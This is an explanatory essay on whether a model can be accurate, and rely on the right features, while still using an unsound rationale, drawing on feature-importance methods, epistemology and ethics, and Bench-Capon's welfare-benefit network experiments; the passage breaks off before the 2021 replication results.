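# Whether an accurate model with correct feature importance can still have unsound reasons

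## Right answers, important features and sound reasons

People who rely on a machine-learning model usually check how often its answers are right and which pieces of information, or features, those answers depend on. A model can pass both checks and still combine the right features in a way that does not justify its answers. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij studied neural networks that decided claims for a fictional welfare benefit, and found that high accuracy and high importance for the correct features do not guarantee a sound rationale. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), by the same researchers, defines a rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. A sound rationale uses the features in the way that justifies the decision.

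An invented example shows how the two checks can fail together. Suppose a benefits office should pay a claim only if the claimant has both proof of address and proof of income, but a model has learned a rule under which either document is enough. Only 1% of claimants bring exactly one document, and the rest bring both or neither.

| Documents held | Share of claims | Correct decision | Model's decision |
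|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.5% | Pay | Pay |
| Neither | 49.5% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Address only | 0.5% | Refuse | Pay |
| Income only | 0.5% | Refuse | Pay |

The model is correct on 9,900 of the 10,000 claims, or 99%. Like the true rule, it uses only the two documents. But it is wrong on all 100 claims in the last two rows, which are the only claims where "both" and "either" give different results.

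A cruder model that checked proof of address and ignored income would be wrong about only the fifty claimants who have proof of address alone, so its accuracy would be 99.5%. On this mix of claims, it would score higher than a model that uses both pieces of evidence but applies the wrong rule.

### What accuracy measures

A model of this kind is a program that takes in features, which are pieces of information about a case, and returns an answer. Its decision rule comes from training and isn't written by hand. A computer runs the program on many past cases with known correct answers and gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* compares this to a student who studies a set of questions and their answers and can then answer new questions on the same topic.

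A model can also get answers right by memorising its training cases, as a student might memorise an answer sheet. Developers guard against this by holding some cases back from training and trying the finished model on these cases, called the test set. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. A model that gets forty predictions right and ten wrong is 80% accurate.

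Accuracy counts every test case equally. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training cases, so a situation that is rare in the office's files is also rare in the test set. If one-document claims make up 1% of both, getting all of them wrong lowers a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point, however important those claims are legally.

A different test, made up only of one-document claims, would expose the lax model, which would score zero. This is a dedicated test set, designed so that only a system that has learned a particular condition can answer its cases correctly. Steging and colleagues compare the idea to unit testing in software, where programmers check one component at a time against known results. But whoever builds the test must already know which condition to target, which is easy here because the rule is written down but may not be for a model that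 reads X-rays.

### What SHAP and LIME do

Feature importance seems to avoid that difficulty, since it starts from the model and needs no written rule. An importance score measures how much a feature affects a model's output. The score is local if it concerns one case, such as the model's refusal of a particular claimant, and global if it averages over many.

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted methods of their kind. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight of fifteen experts mentioned methods from the SHAP family and seven mentioned LIME. SHAP was also the most common method in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), with seventeen studies against seven for the runner-up. In their general form, both methods change a model's inputs and measure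 how its output changes, without examining the model's internals.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method makes many altered copies of one case, for example by deleting some words from a text or greying out some patches of a photograph, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The simpler model gives each word or patch a single weight, and these weights are the importance scores.

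Christoph Molnar gives an example of a spam filter in *LIME*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The filter assigns the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. Of five altered copies, the two that keep the word "channel!" also score 0.99, and the three without it score 0.17. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large weight and gives "visit" and the winking face none. This result holds only in the neighbourhood of that one comment, and there is no settled way to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be. Molnar shows a case in which changing the width reverses the explanation.

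SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, which is the best guess when nothing is known about a case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how SHAP gets from that average to the actual prediction by revealing the features one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected output. The size of each change can depend on the order. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10% and its prediction for one patient is 40%. Revealing the patient's age first might raise the expected risk from 10% to 25%, and blood pressure would then raise it to 40%. If blood pressure came first, it might raise the risk only from 10% to 20%, leaving 20 points for age. SHAP averages over all the orders, so age receives 17.5 points and blood pressure 12.5. This general method of averaging gives the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game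 theory. The scores always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the actual one, which is 30 points here.

Both methods are local. To describe a whole model, SHAP users commonly average the absolute value of each feature's score across all training cases, then rank the features by that average. More generally, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents tools for understanding a whole model by combining many local explanations. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had experience with such tools, and all ten used averaged rankings somewhere in their work. One purpose they mentioned was to check that the most important features matched their expectations. One developer, a doctoral student who worked with medical data, called rankings somewhat arbitrary but thought they could at least show whether a model was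 "relying on reasonable features".

The averaging loses information, as Okeson and colleagues show. They trained one model to predict who earns over $50,000 and another to predict the risk of death, and age was the most important feature in both. That ranking doesn't show whether age matters equally for everyone or far more for some people. A global score can hide behaviour that appears only in a small group of cases, and the lax benefits model goes wrong in such a group. One-document claims contribute 1% of both its average importance and its accuracy.

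### The husky and the snow

Importance scores became well regarded because people could use them to find a simpler kind of fault. In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

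Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After LIME marked the parts of each image that drove the prediction, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and without a comparison group, some of the change may come from asking the same people twice. Still, the change is large and in the expected direction.

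The same paper also describes a flawed text classifier that nobody had rigged. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-back posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and are unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to chance. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by test accuracy would have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

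In both cases, a person compares the list of important features with what they already know and finds something that does not belong, such as snow in a list of features for recognizing wolves. This works because the model's fault is in which feature it uses. The lax benefits model's list contains exactly the two documents the regulations name, so a reader who checks it against the regulations will find nothing out of place.

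In a similar case, a heatmap for a classifier of horse pictures highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to occur mainly with one class. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the general lesson people drew from this, that heatmaps can systematically reveal such shortcuts. It argues that the scores depend more on how salient a feature is than on how informative it is for the task. If so, a strong score for a suspicious feature is a reason to investigate but not conclusive evidence. This doubt does not apply to the husky classifier, because its makers knew how they had built it and had tried it on other pictures.

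### Four meanings of "correct importance"

"Correct feature importance" can mean two things. The scores may correctly describe the model, as when they show that it relies on snow and it does. Or the features may be relevant to the task, as proof of income is to whether a claimant should be paid. The husky explanation was correct in the first sense, which made it evidence against the classifier. The benefits model's unsound reasons are hard to detect because its feature importance is correct in both senses.

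The comparison can also be loose or strict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies when they would say that two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Their answers concern agreement between methods, but they also give a usable list of what "correct" might mean if the true rule replaces one of the two explanations.

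In the loosest sense, feature importance is correct if the right set of features ranks highest. Of the 25 people, 21 called this set the most critical piece of information they used, and they typically looked at the top five or ten features. A stricter definition also requires the right ranking within the set, which 18 said they considered carefully. A third requirement is the right direction of effect, which mattered to 19. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

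The fourth and strictest meaning is the right score in every case. Hardly anyone in the interviews asked for this, since 24 of the 25 interviewees thought that scores from different methods are not comparable. LIME returns the weights of a small fitted model, while SHAP returns shares of a prediction. Even the strictest measure from Krishna and colleagues requires only the same features in the same positions with the same signs, not the same values.

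It matters a good deal which of the four conditions a study has tested. Averaged over all claims, the lax benefits model meets the first three. It uses both documents, they are equally important, as they would be under the true rule, and holding either one counts in favour of payment. The fourth condition is far stronger. The SHAP scores for a claim and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction for that claim, so someone who had the exact scores for every possible claim could recover all of the model's decisions by addition, including the hundred bad ones. But having all those scores amounts to already knowing the decision rule case by case, and a bar chart of the top features gives far less information than that.

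Accuracy and feature importance should also be kept apart because two models can agree in their predictions and still receive different importance scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found this in a study of 93,510 comparisons. The scores differed greatly between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. Someone who picks a tree over a linear model for its accuracy is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, which features people will later cite as the reasons for its predictions.

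### A wrong rule and a wrong procedure

An unsound rationale can mean two things, which require different evidence. The first is an error in the decision rule, the complete mapping from inputs to outputs that a model has learned. The benefits model has this fault. It gives wrong answers for certain inputs, but its accuracy stays high because the test set rarely contains them.

Steging and colleagues found a less artificial instance in Dutch tort law, the part of the civil code that determines when people must compensate others for damage they have caused. They reduced the law to ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on roughly a third of them. The networks scored between 98% and 99% on the general test. One condition of liability is that the act can be imputed to the person. When the researchers built cases in which only that condition failed, their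 largest network wrongly predicted a duty to pay in 87.5% of them.

The second possibility is that the decision rule is right for every input, but the procedure, meaning the internal steps that compute it, does not justify the answers. For example, a clerk in the benefits office might refuse everyone without a proof of address because he thinks they are liars, and everyone without a proof of income because of a regulation that was repealed years ago. He pays claimants who have both documents, so his decision is correct in all four situations in the table, but he has no good reason for any of his refusals.

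No collection of test claims can expose him, because he gets every claim right. Some networks in the tort law experiments are in a similar position. When training covered all the possible cases, networks with one or two hidden layers (the intermediate stages of computation) answered all 1,024 correctly. Their decision rule is therefore correct, but the score doesn't show how they compute it. Steging and colleagues remark that when all the cases are available, a simple lookup table would most likely perform as well. Such a table would store the answers without applying any legal concept.

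Whether a lookup table is an unsound rationale depends on where its entries came from. If an official copied them from the statute, the statute justifies each one. If they merely record what the office did in earlier years, each is only as sound as the earlier decision. The clerk's procedure is more clearly unsound, and it can lead to an error even after years of correct decisions. If someone persuades him that a claimant without proof of address is honest, he may pay the claim.

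## Philosophical accounts of being right for the right reasons

The clerk in the benefits office decides every claim correctly but has no good reason for any of his refusals. Philosophers have long studied people like him. In epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, they ask what a belief needs besides being true, and in ethics they ask when someone who does the right thing deserves credit for it. Few of these philosophers had computers in mind, but some of their cases have the same structure as the lax benefits model, in which a bad step leads from the right considerations to the right conclusion.

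### Luck and good reasons

Under a traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) shows that these conditions are not enough.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, but he doesn't know either fact. His belief is true, and he inferred it correctly from strong evidence. But he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and his evidence is about the coins in Jones's.

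Smith reasons well, but one of his premises is false, and a coincidence hides the error. Drawing a bad inference from good evidence is a different failing, and philosophers needed another distinction to describe it.

### Having good reasons and using them

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010) introduces the distinction between these two kinds of justification with an example of two jurors. Miss Knowit and Miss Not have both followed Mr. Mansour's trial closely, so both have good reason to believe that he is guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Epistemologists say that both jurors have propositional justification, meaning good reasons for the belief, but that only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, because only her belief rests on those reasons. They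 use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it.

The husky classifier resembles Miss Not. The animal in each photograph had features that could have supported the right answer, but the classifier's answer depended on the snow.

According to the view that Turri calls orthodox, the two jurors differ only in what they base their beliefs on. The view holds that if certain reasons justify a proposition for someone, and she believes it on the basis of those reasons, her belief is justified. Turri quotes versions of it from six publications. If this view were correct, evidence that a model relies on the right features would strongly support the claim that its rationale is sound. Turri thinks the view is false because it leaves out how the person uses the reasons, which can be used badly just as a carpenter can build a bad deck with the finest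 tools and lumber.

Two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, provide the counterexample. Both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened to kill the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the murder weapon. Miss Proper reasons that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper reaches the same conclusion, but she reasons that the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely according to the tea leaves. Both rely on the right facts and treat them as evidence of guilt, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified.

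A defender of the orthodox view might object that the tea leaves are an extra reason, so Miss Improper's belief does not rest on the evidence alone. Turri answers that people rarely believe anything for only the reasons that justify it, so a principle limited to such cases would apply to very few beliefs. He also gives a case with no extra reason. Mr. Ponens and Mr. F.A. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Each man concludes from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, the valid rule for inferring "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Lacy uses a rule that Turri names modus profusus, which allows any conclusion to be drawn from any two premises, including that the Pistons will win. Lacy's belief is unjustified, although he has the same premises and conclusion as Ponens.

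Lacy's case is the closest philosophical parallel to the lax benefits model when it pays a claimant who has both documents. In both cases the rule is faulty, but the fault shows only when someone checks what the rule would produce from other inputs.

Miss Improper's fault is harder to find by testing. She uses the same rule as Miss Proper, that these four facts show guilt, and the two would agree about every defendant for whom the tea leaves happened to match good sense. Her fault lies in how she came to accept the rule. In this she is more like the clerk, and exposing her would mean asking how she reached her verdict as well as what it was.

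Turri argues that these judgements do not depend on any particular theory of basing. Some philosophers think that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, and others think that the person must regard the reason as a good one. Turri stipulates that both conditions hold for Ponens and Lacy, and the difference between the two men remains. Jonathan Kvanvig, who defends the orthodox view, sometimes requires a belief to rest "properly" on its reasons. This could rescue the view, but Turri points out that Kvanvig never explains what "properly" requires, so the difference between Ponens and Lacy is still unexplained.

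Turri himself suggests that people have good reason to believe something because they have some way of coming to believe it that would make the belief justified, which reverses the usual order of explanation. The difficult case for this proposal is Ron, who knows that invading Iran would be catastrophically stupid, and that if so, the United States ought not to do it. After years of talk radio, he cannot draw the conclusion, yet he still seems to have good reason to draw it. Turri replies that we judge Ron by what a normal adult could do with the same knowledge. The counterexamples to the orthodox view do not depend on whether this reply works.

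### Right acts and their motives

Immanuel Kant described an ethical counterpart of these cases in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so even a child can buy from him safely. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant accepted that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but thought his honesty has no moral worth because he does not act from duty. As long as honesty is profitable, his account books will look the same as those of a shopkeeper who is honest on principle.

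Many later philosophers have found Kant's standard, acting from duty, too narrow. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he thinks his duty is to turn Jim in. Huck therefore cannot be acting from duty, but Arpaly argues that he deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes it right to help him. Julia Markovits argues similarly in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) that an act has moral worth if the reasons that motivate it coincide with the reasons that justify it.

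One objection to such views is that good motives can lead to right acts by luck. In 1981, Barbara Herman imagined someone who, out of sympathy, helps a thief struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, not knowing that the stranger is a thief. If the load had been legitimate, the same sympathy would have led to a right act, but apparently only because of who happened to need help. Markovits replies that the worth of an act does not depend on what the person would have done in other circumstances. A fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers deserves full credit, even if he would have abandoned them had his dog needed him.

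That reply is persuasive about praise, which concerns one act that has already happened. It is less helpful to an office choosing a model, because the office needs to know how the model will decide future claims, so what the model would do in other circumstances matters a great deal. Markovits's formula also leaves open how a person combines several reasons, which is the subject of a separate debate in ethics.

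### Why weights are not enough

The usual picture of deciding between reasons is a pair of scales. *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan, 1992) gives the example of someone who can rescue a drowning person only by stealing a boat. They should take the boat only if the reason to save the person outweighs the reason not to steal. The simplest way to make this picture exact is to give every consideration a fixed weight and add up the weights.

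Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the assumption that moral factors combine additively. He was targeting a popular style of argument. The best-known example, which Brown (2020) describes in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems worse, so Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. His conclusion follows only if that difference contributes the same amount in every situation.

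The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes two of Kagan's objections to arguing from a pair of cases that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die. The first is that we can describe another such pair in which the killing seems far worse, so the same style of argument would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not. Kagan also questions the assumption that the moral factors in a case add up, since they could, for example, multiply.

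The choice between adding and multiplying matters in practice. Suppose the benefits office scores each document as 1 if the claimant has it and 0 if not, and multiplies the two scores. The result is 1 only for claimants who have both documents, which is what the regulations require. Under this rule, proof of income makes no difference for someone without proof of address, so it has no fixed weight.

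In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling gives a proof of the objection to adding. He discusses two kinds of case, which match the two rules in the benefits office. In some cases a person ought to act only if two factors are both present, and in others either factor is enough. Keeling counts a factor as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies it by its weight, and adds the results. If both documents have a weight of 1, the totals are:

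| Documents held | Total | Pay if the total is above 0 | Pay if the total is 0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Pay | Pay |
| Exactly one | 0 | Refuse | Pay |
| Neither | −2 | Refuse | Refuse |

With the same weights, the first way of treating a total of zero produces the correct rule and the second produces the lax one. Changing the weights would not make both rules possible with the same threshold. If payment requires a total above zero, the lax rule must give address more weight than income to pay people who have only proof of address, but must do the reverse to pay people who have only proof of income. A similar contradiction arises for the correct rule if a total of zero is enough.

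Jonathan Dancy argues that even the direction in which a consideration counts can change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he says that if an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has just taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Similarly, if an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons. In statistical terms, it is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

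Keeling's method shows that no fixed weights give the correct answer in all four situations involving the drug. "Red" is the right answer for an object that looks red to someone who has not taken the drug, and for an object that looks blue to someone who has. Each factor's value in one of these situations is the negative of its value in the other, so the totals are also negatives of each other, and both can pass only if zero counts as a pass. "Red" is the wrong answer in the remaining two situations. Their totals are also negatives of each other, so both can fail only if zero counts as a fail, which contradicts the first requirement.

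Additive weighing is still attractive because it is simple and fits the common experience of being pulled in different directions when making a decision. Defenders such as Roger Crisp can answer that only ultimate reasons need to add up. Keeling imagines a bomb that goes off if exactly one of two villains reaches a switch. How each villain's success matters depends on whether the other succeeds, but the ultimate reason to panic is that the bomb will go off. Defenders can similarly say that, in the drug case, "red" is supported by the fact that the object looks red to someone whose vision is working normally.

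Keeling accepts that this defence can answer the bomb example, but he doubts that it works in every case. Philosophers commonly treat honesty and justice as ultimate reasons. Keeling argues that a witness who saw a defendant plotting against the state should testify to it only if doing so is both honest and just, since the state may be illegitimate. But if a student learns that an examiner has swapped her grade with her friend's and does not intend to fix it, either honesty or justice alone would be reason enough to tell the friend. Keeling concedes that people can always quibble with such examples, and the dispute is hard to settle without an agreed list of ultimate reasons.

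Another defence adds a constant to the total. Subtracting 1 from each total in the table leaves only claimants with both documents above zero, and adding 1 also puts those with just one document above zero. Keeling objects that the constant does not correspond to anything people notice when they deliberate, and that the two kinds of case need different constants. Choosing the constant by first asking what one ought to do would be circular. This is a serious problem for a theory of ethics but much less of one for a trained model, where the constant can be another number that training adjusts. A model that adds can therefore learn either of the two rules for documents, though not the rule for the drug. But someone who looks only at its weights cannot tell which rule it has learned.

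Brown also considers whether the dispute has any substance, since it may always be possible to find values for the parts that add up to the value of the whole. He concludes that adding is trivial in this way for some kinds of parts and wholes, such as propositions, but not for others, such as material objects. Similarly, SHAP scores add up however the model uses its features, so their adding up is no evidence that the model itself works by adding.

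### A machine with every answer stored

A lookup table for the Dutch tort law cases would need only 1,024 entries. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a vastly bigger table to argue against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. That view refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

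Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could list every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would always have a sensible reply, but Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to a programmer who thought of the pun in advance.

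Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. If Martians behaved just like humans but had very different psychological mechanisms, he says, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of processing but allows many others. So when networks compute the same rule by different procedures, more than one of the procedures may be sound.

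One objection is that Block has redefined "intelligent". He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of Jones as a genius, although his moves are as good as before. Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for impressive performances that only reflect someone else's ability.

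Nobody could build the conversation machine. Even if the person had only a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10<sup>60</sup> conversations. Block claims only that the machine is possible in principle, which is enough for his argument. The size of the number is also some evidence in favour of real systems, since a program that gives sensible answers to far more inputs than it could store must be doing something other than looking them up, though what it does may still be unsound. Block's argument is also about intelligence, and an unintelligent source can be trustworthy. For example, people who rely on a table of sums are usually right to do so, although the table contains no intelligence.

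### Reliability as justification

Alvin Goldman set out a theory of justification called reliabilism in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Roughly, it holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, although few of them could explain how vision works. On this view, the process need not resemble an argument, and the person need not be able to defend it. Some defenders of opaque medical models reason in a similar way.

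Reliabilism yields the same judgments as Turri's about his examples. Goldman requires that an inference method usually lead from true premises to true conclusions. Modus ponens always does, while modus profusus can lead to any conclusion. Reading tea leaves is an unreliable way to judge the strength of evidence. Turri compares his own proposal with Goldman's definition of when someone would be justified in believing something. Both refer to a good way of forming the belief that is available to the person.

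Strange processes that happen to be reliable are harder cases. In 1980, Laurence BonJour described Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power. It leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational because nothing supports it from Norman's own point of view. A committed reliabilist can reply that Norman understands his power no less than most people understand their eyesight. But most people have a lifetime of evidence that their eyes can be trusted, and Norman has no such record. An office that has thoroughly tested its model does have one, so it is in a better position than Norman.

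Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a different objection in 1998, known as the generality problem. One can describe the process that produces a belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description. The lax benefits model is 99% reliable on this office's claims as a whole and 0% reliable on claims with exactly one document. A claim that it wrongly pays on proof of address alone belongs to both groups, and the definition of reliabilism does not specify which figure counts. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose, but none is generally accepted.

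This makes reliability less independent of sound reasoning than it first appears. Judging whether a model is reliable for a particular claimant requires deciding which other claims are relevantly similar. In the benefits office, the obvious way to decide is to consult the regulations, which show that the combination of documents matters.

### Whether language models can be irrational

Turri's jurors and Kant's shopkeeper are people, so it makes sense to criticise them for reasoning or acting badly. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether the same criticism can apply to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They distinguish the irrational, such as a person who breaks a norm by holding contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which no such norm applies. They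 are asking about the internal states that lead to a model's answers, not about the weaker sense of "rational" that means only that a system does what it is supposed to do.

Some researchers doubt that these states are about the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that such models probably capture important parts of meaning, because much of it consists in how concepts relate to one another. Hofweber and colleagues leave this dispute aside and argue that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In its first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text. If an inaccurate internal picture of the world helped it do that more efficiently, the inaccuracy would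 not be a defect. Hofweber and colleagues infer that a model with only this training has no beliefs. There is also no reason for it to be consistent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that later training can change this. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and then adjust the model to produce answers that would earn higher ratings. In their view, this makes truth part of what the model's internal states are for, and inconsistency becomes a fault. They acknowledge that the argument is weakened by the fact that raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true.

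They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement. They ask the model whether the statement is true, add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divide this sum by the total probability of saying either yes or no, which excludes evasive answers. If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to changing the subject, its degree of belief is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. To be coherent, its degree of belief in the statement's negation should then be 0.25. This method measures only the belief that a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

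Coherence is a weak standard, since Lacy's beliefs about the Spurs and the Pistons meet it even though he has no justification for his conclusion. Hofweber and colleagues treat reasoning, in which each step must properly support the next, as a further question that depends on whether norms of rationality apply to language models.

The small networks that decide welfare claims probably have no beliefs by this standard, which would make them as arational as the toaster. Their rules can still be unsound, because the regulations determine what justifies a payment. A rule that pays claimants who have only one document conflicts with those regulations whether or not the network has beliefs.

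## Experiments in which the correct rule is known

To show that a network has learned an unsound rule, someone has to know the correct one, but people often use machine learning because nobody can write the rule down. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit and writing its rule himself. He generated thousands of claims from the rule and trained networks on the claims alone, so he could compare what the networks had learned with the correct rule.

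The "open texture" of the title refers to legal concepts whose limits the law does not fully define. Some researchers hoped that networks could learn such concepts from past cases, without an expert to analyse them. Bench-Capon asked whether the networks would decide cases correctly and whether anyone who examined the networks would find an acceptable rationale.

### A benefit with six conditions

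The imaginary benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

1. They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. They have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
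6. They live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features determine the answer, five of them for the contributions. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features to see whether the networks could find the relevant ones. He expected the first and last conditions to be difficult because each contains an interaction. Gender matters only for people aged 60 to 64, and living near the hospital can count for or against a claimant.

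Half of the 2,400 training claims met all six conditions. The other 1,200 were ineligible, with 200 designed to fail each condition and the remaining details filled in at random. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, and tested them on 2,000 new claims generated the same way. They scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

He then took claimants who met every condition except possibly the first, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved almost everyone, including children. The network with three hidden layers gave age some weight, but it approved people who were far too young and put the gap between men's and women's qualifying ages at fifteen years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. None of the networks took account of patient type and distance. All three reached about 99% accuracy while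 ignoring or badly misjudging two of the six conditions.

### Why four conditions are enough

Bench-Capon explained the high scores by noting that a claim designed to fail one condition usually fails others by chance, so a network can reject it correctly without having learned the condition it was designed to fail. He assumed that a random claim has an even chance of failing any given condition.

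A network that has learned only the spouse condition and treats the other five as met would catch the 200 claims designed to fail that condition. It would also catch about half of the other 1,000 ineligible claims, because those claimants happen not to be the patient's spouse, for a total of about 700 out of 1,200. A network that has learned four conditions would catch the 800 claims designed to fail them. Of the remaining 400, the first of those conditions would catch 200, the second another 100, the third 50 and the fourth 25.

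| Conditions known | Caught by design | Caught by chance | Total caught, of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

The last column includes the 1,200 eligible claims, which these networks always approve. The network with four conditions makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims. Bench-Capon gives its accuracy as 98.95%, very close to what his networks achieved.

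If this explanation is right, the networks should do much worse on ineligible claims that fail only one condition, because a network that misses that failure has no second one to detect. Bench-Capon built such a test, and the scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half of the test claims were eligible, as in his training sets, a network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83.3%. So the networks had probably not learned even four conditions completely.

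He then retrained the networks on data in which every ineligible claim failed exactly one condition. On the single-failure test, the largest network never got much above 80%, but the other two now scored about 98%. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining, so its ordinary accuracy did not reflect the large improvement in its rule.

The new rule was still partly wrong because it accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50, fifteen years too early in both cases, though the five-year gap between them was correct. Bench-Capon could see these errors only because he knew the correct ages. He concluded that a model's accuracy does not prove that its rationale is sound, and that this matters especially in law, where a decision must be justified as well as correct.

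### Twenty times as much data

Steging and colleagues repeated the 1993 experiment in 2021, addressing doubts that its methods were primitive and its training sets too small. They rebuilt the three networks with modern software and trained them on 50,000 claims as well as on 2,400. They generated new data, repeated the whole procedure fifty times and averaged the results.

The experiments used two kinds of data, called type A and type B. In type A data, each ineligible claim fails one condition by design and often others by chance, about four on average. In type B data, each ineligible claim fails exactly one condition. In both types, half of the claims are eligible.

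Steging and colleagues also built two dedicated test sets of 40,000 claims each. In the first, everyone meets the five conditions unrelated to age, while age and gender vary across their whole range. The second does the same for patient type and distance. These are the results for the networks with one hidden layer:

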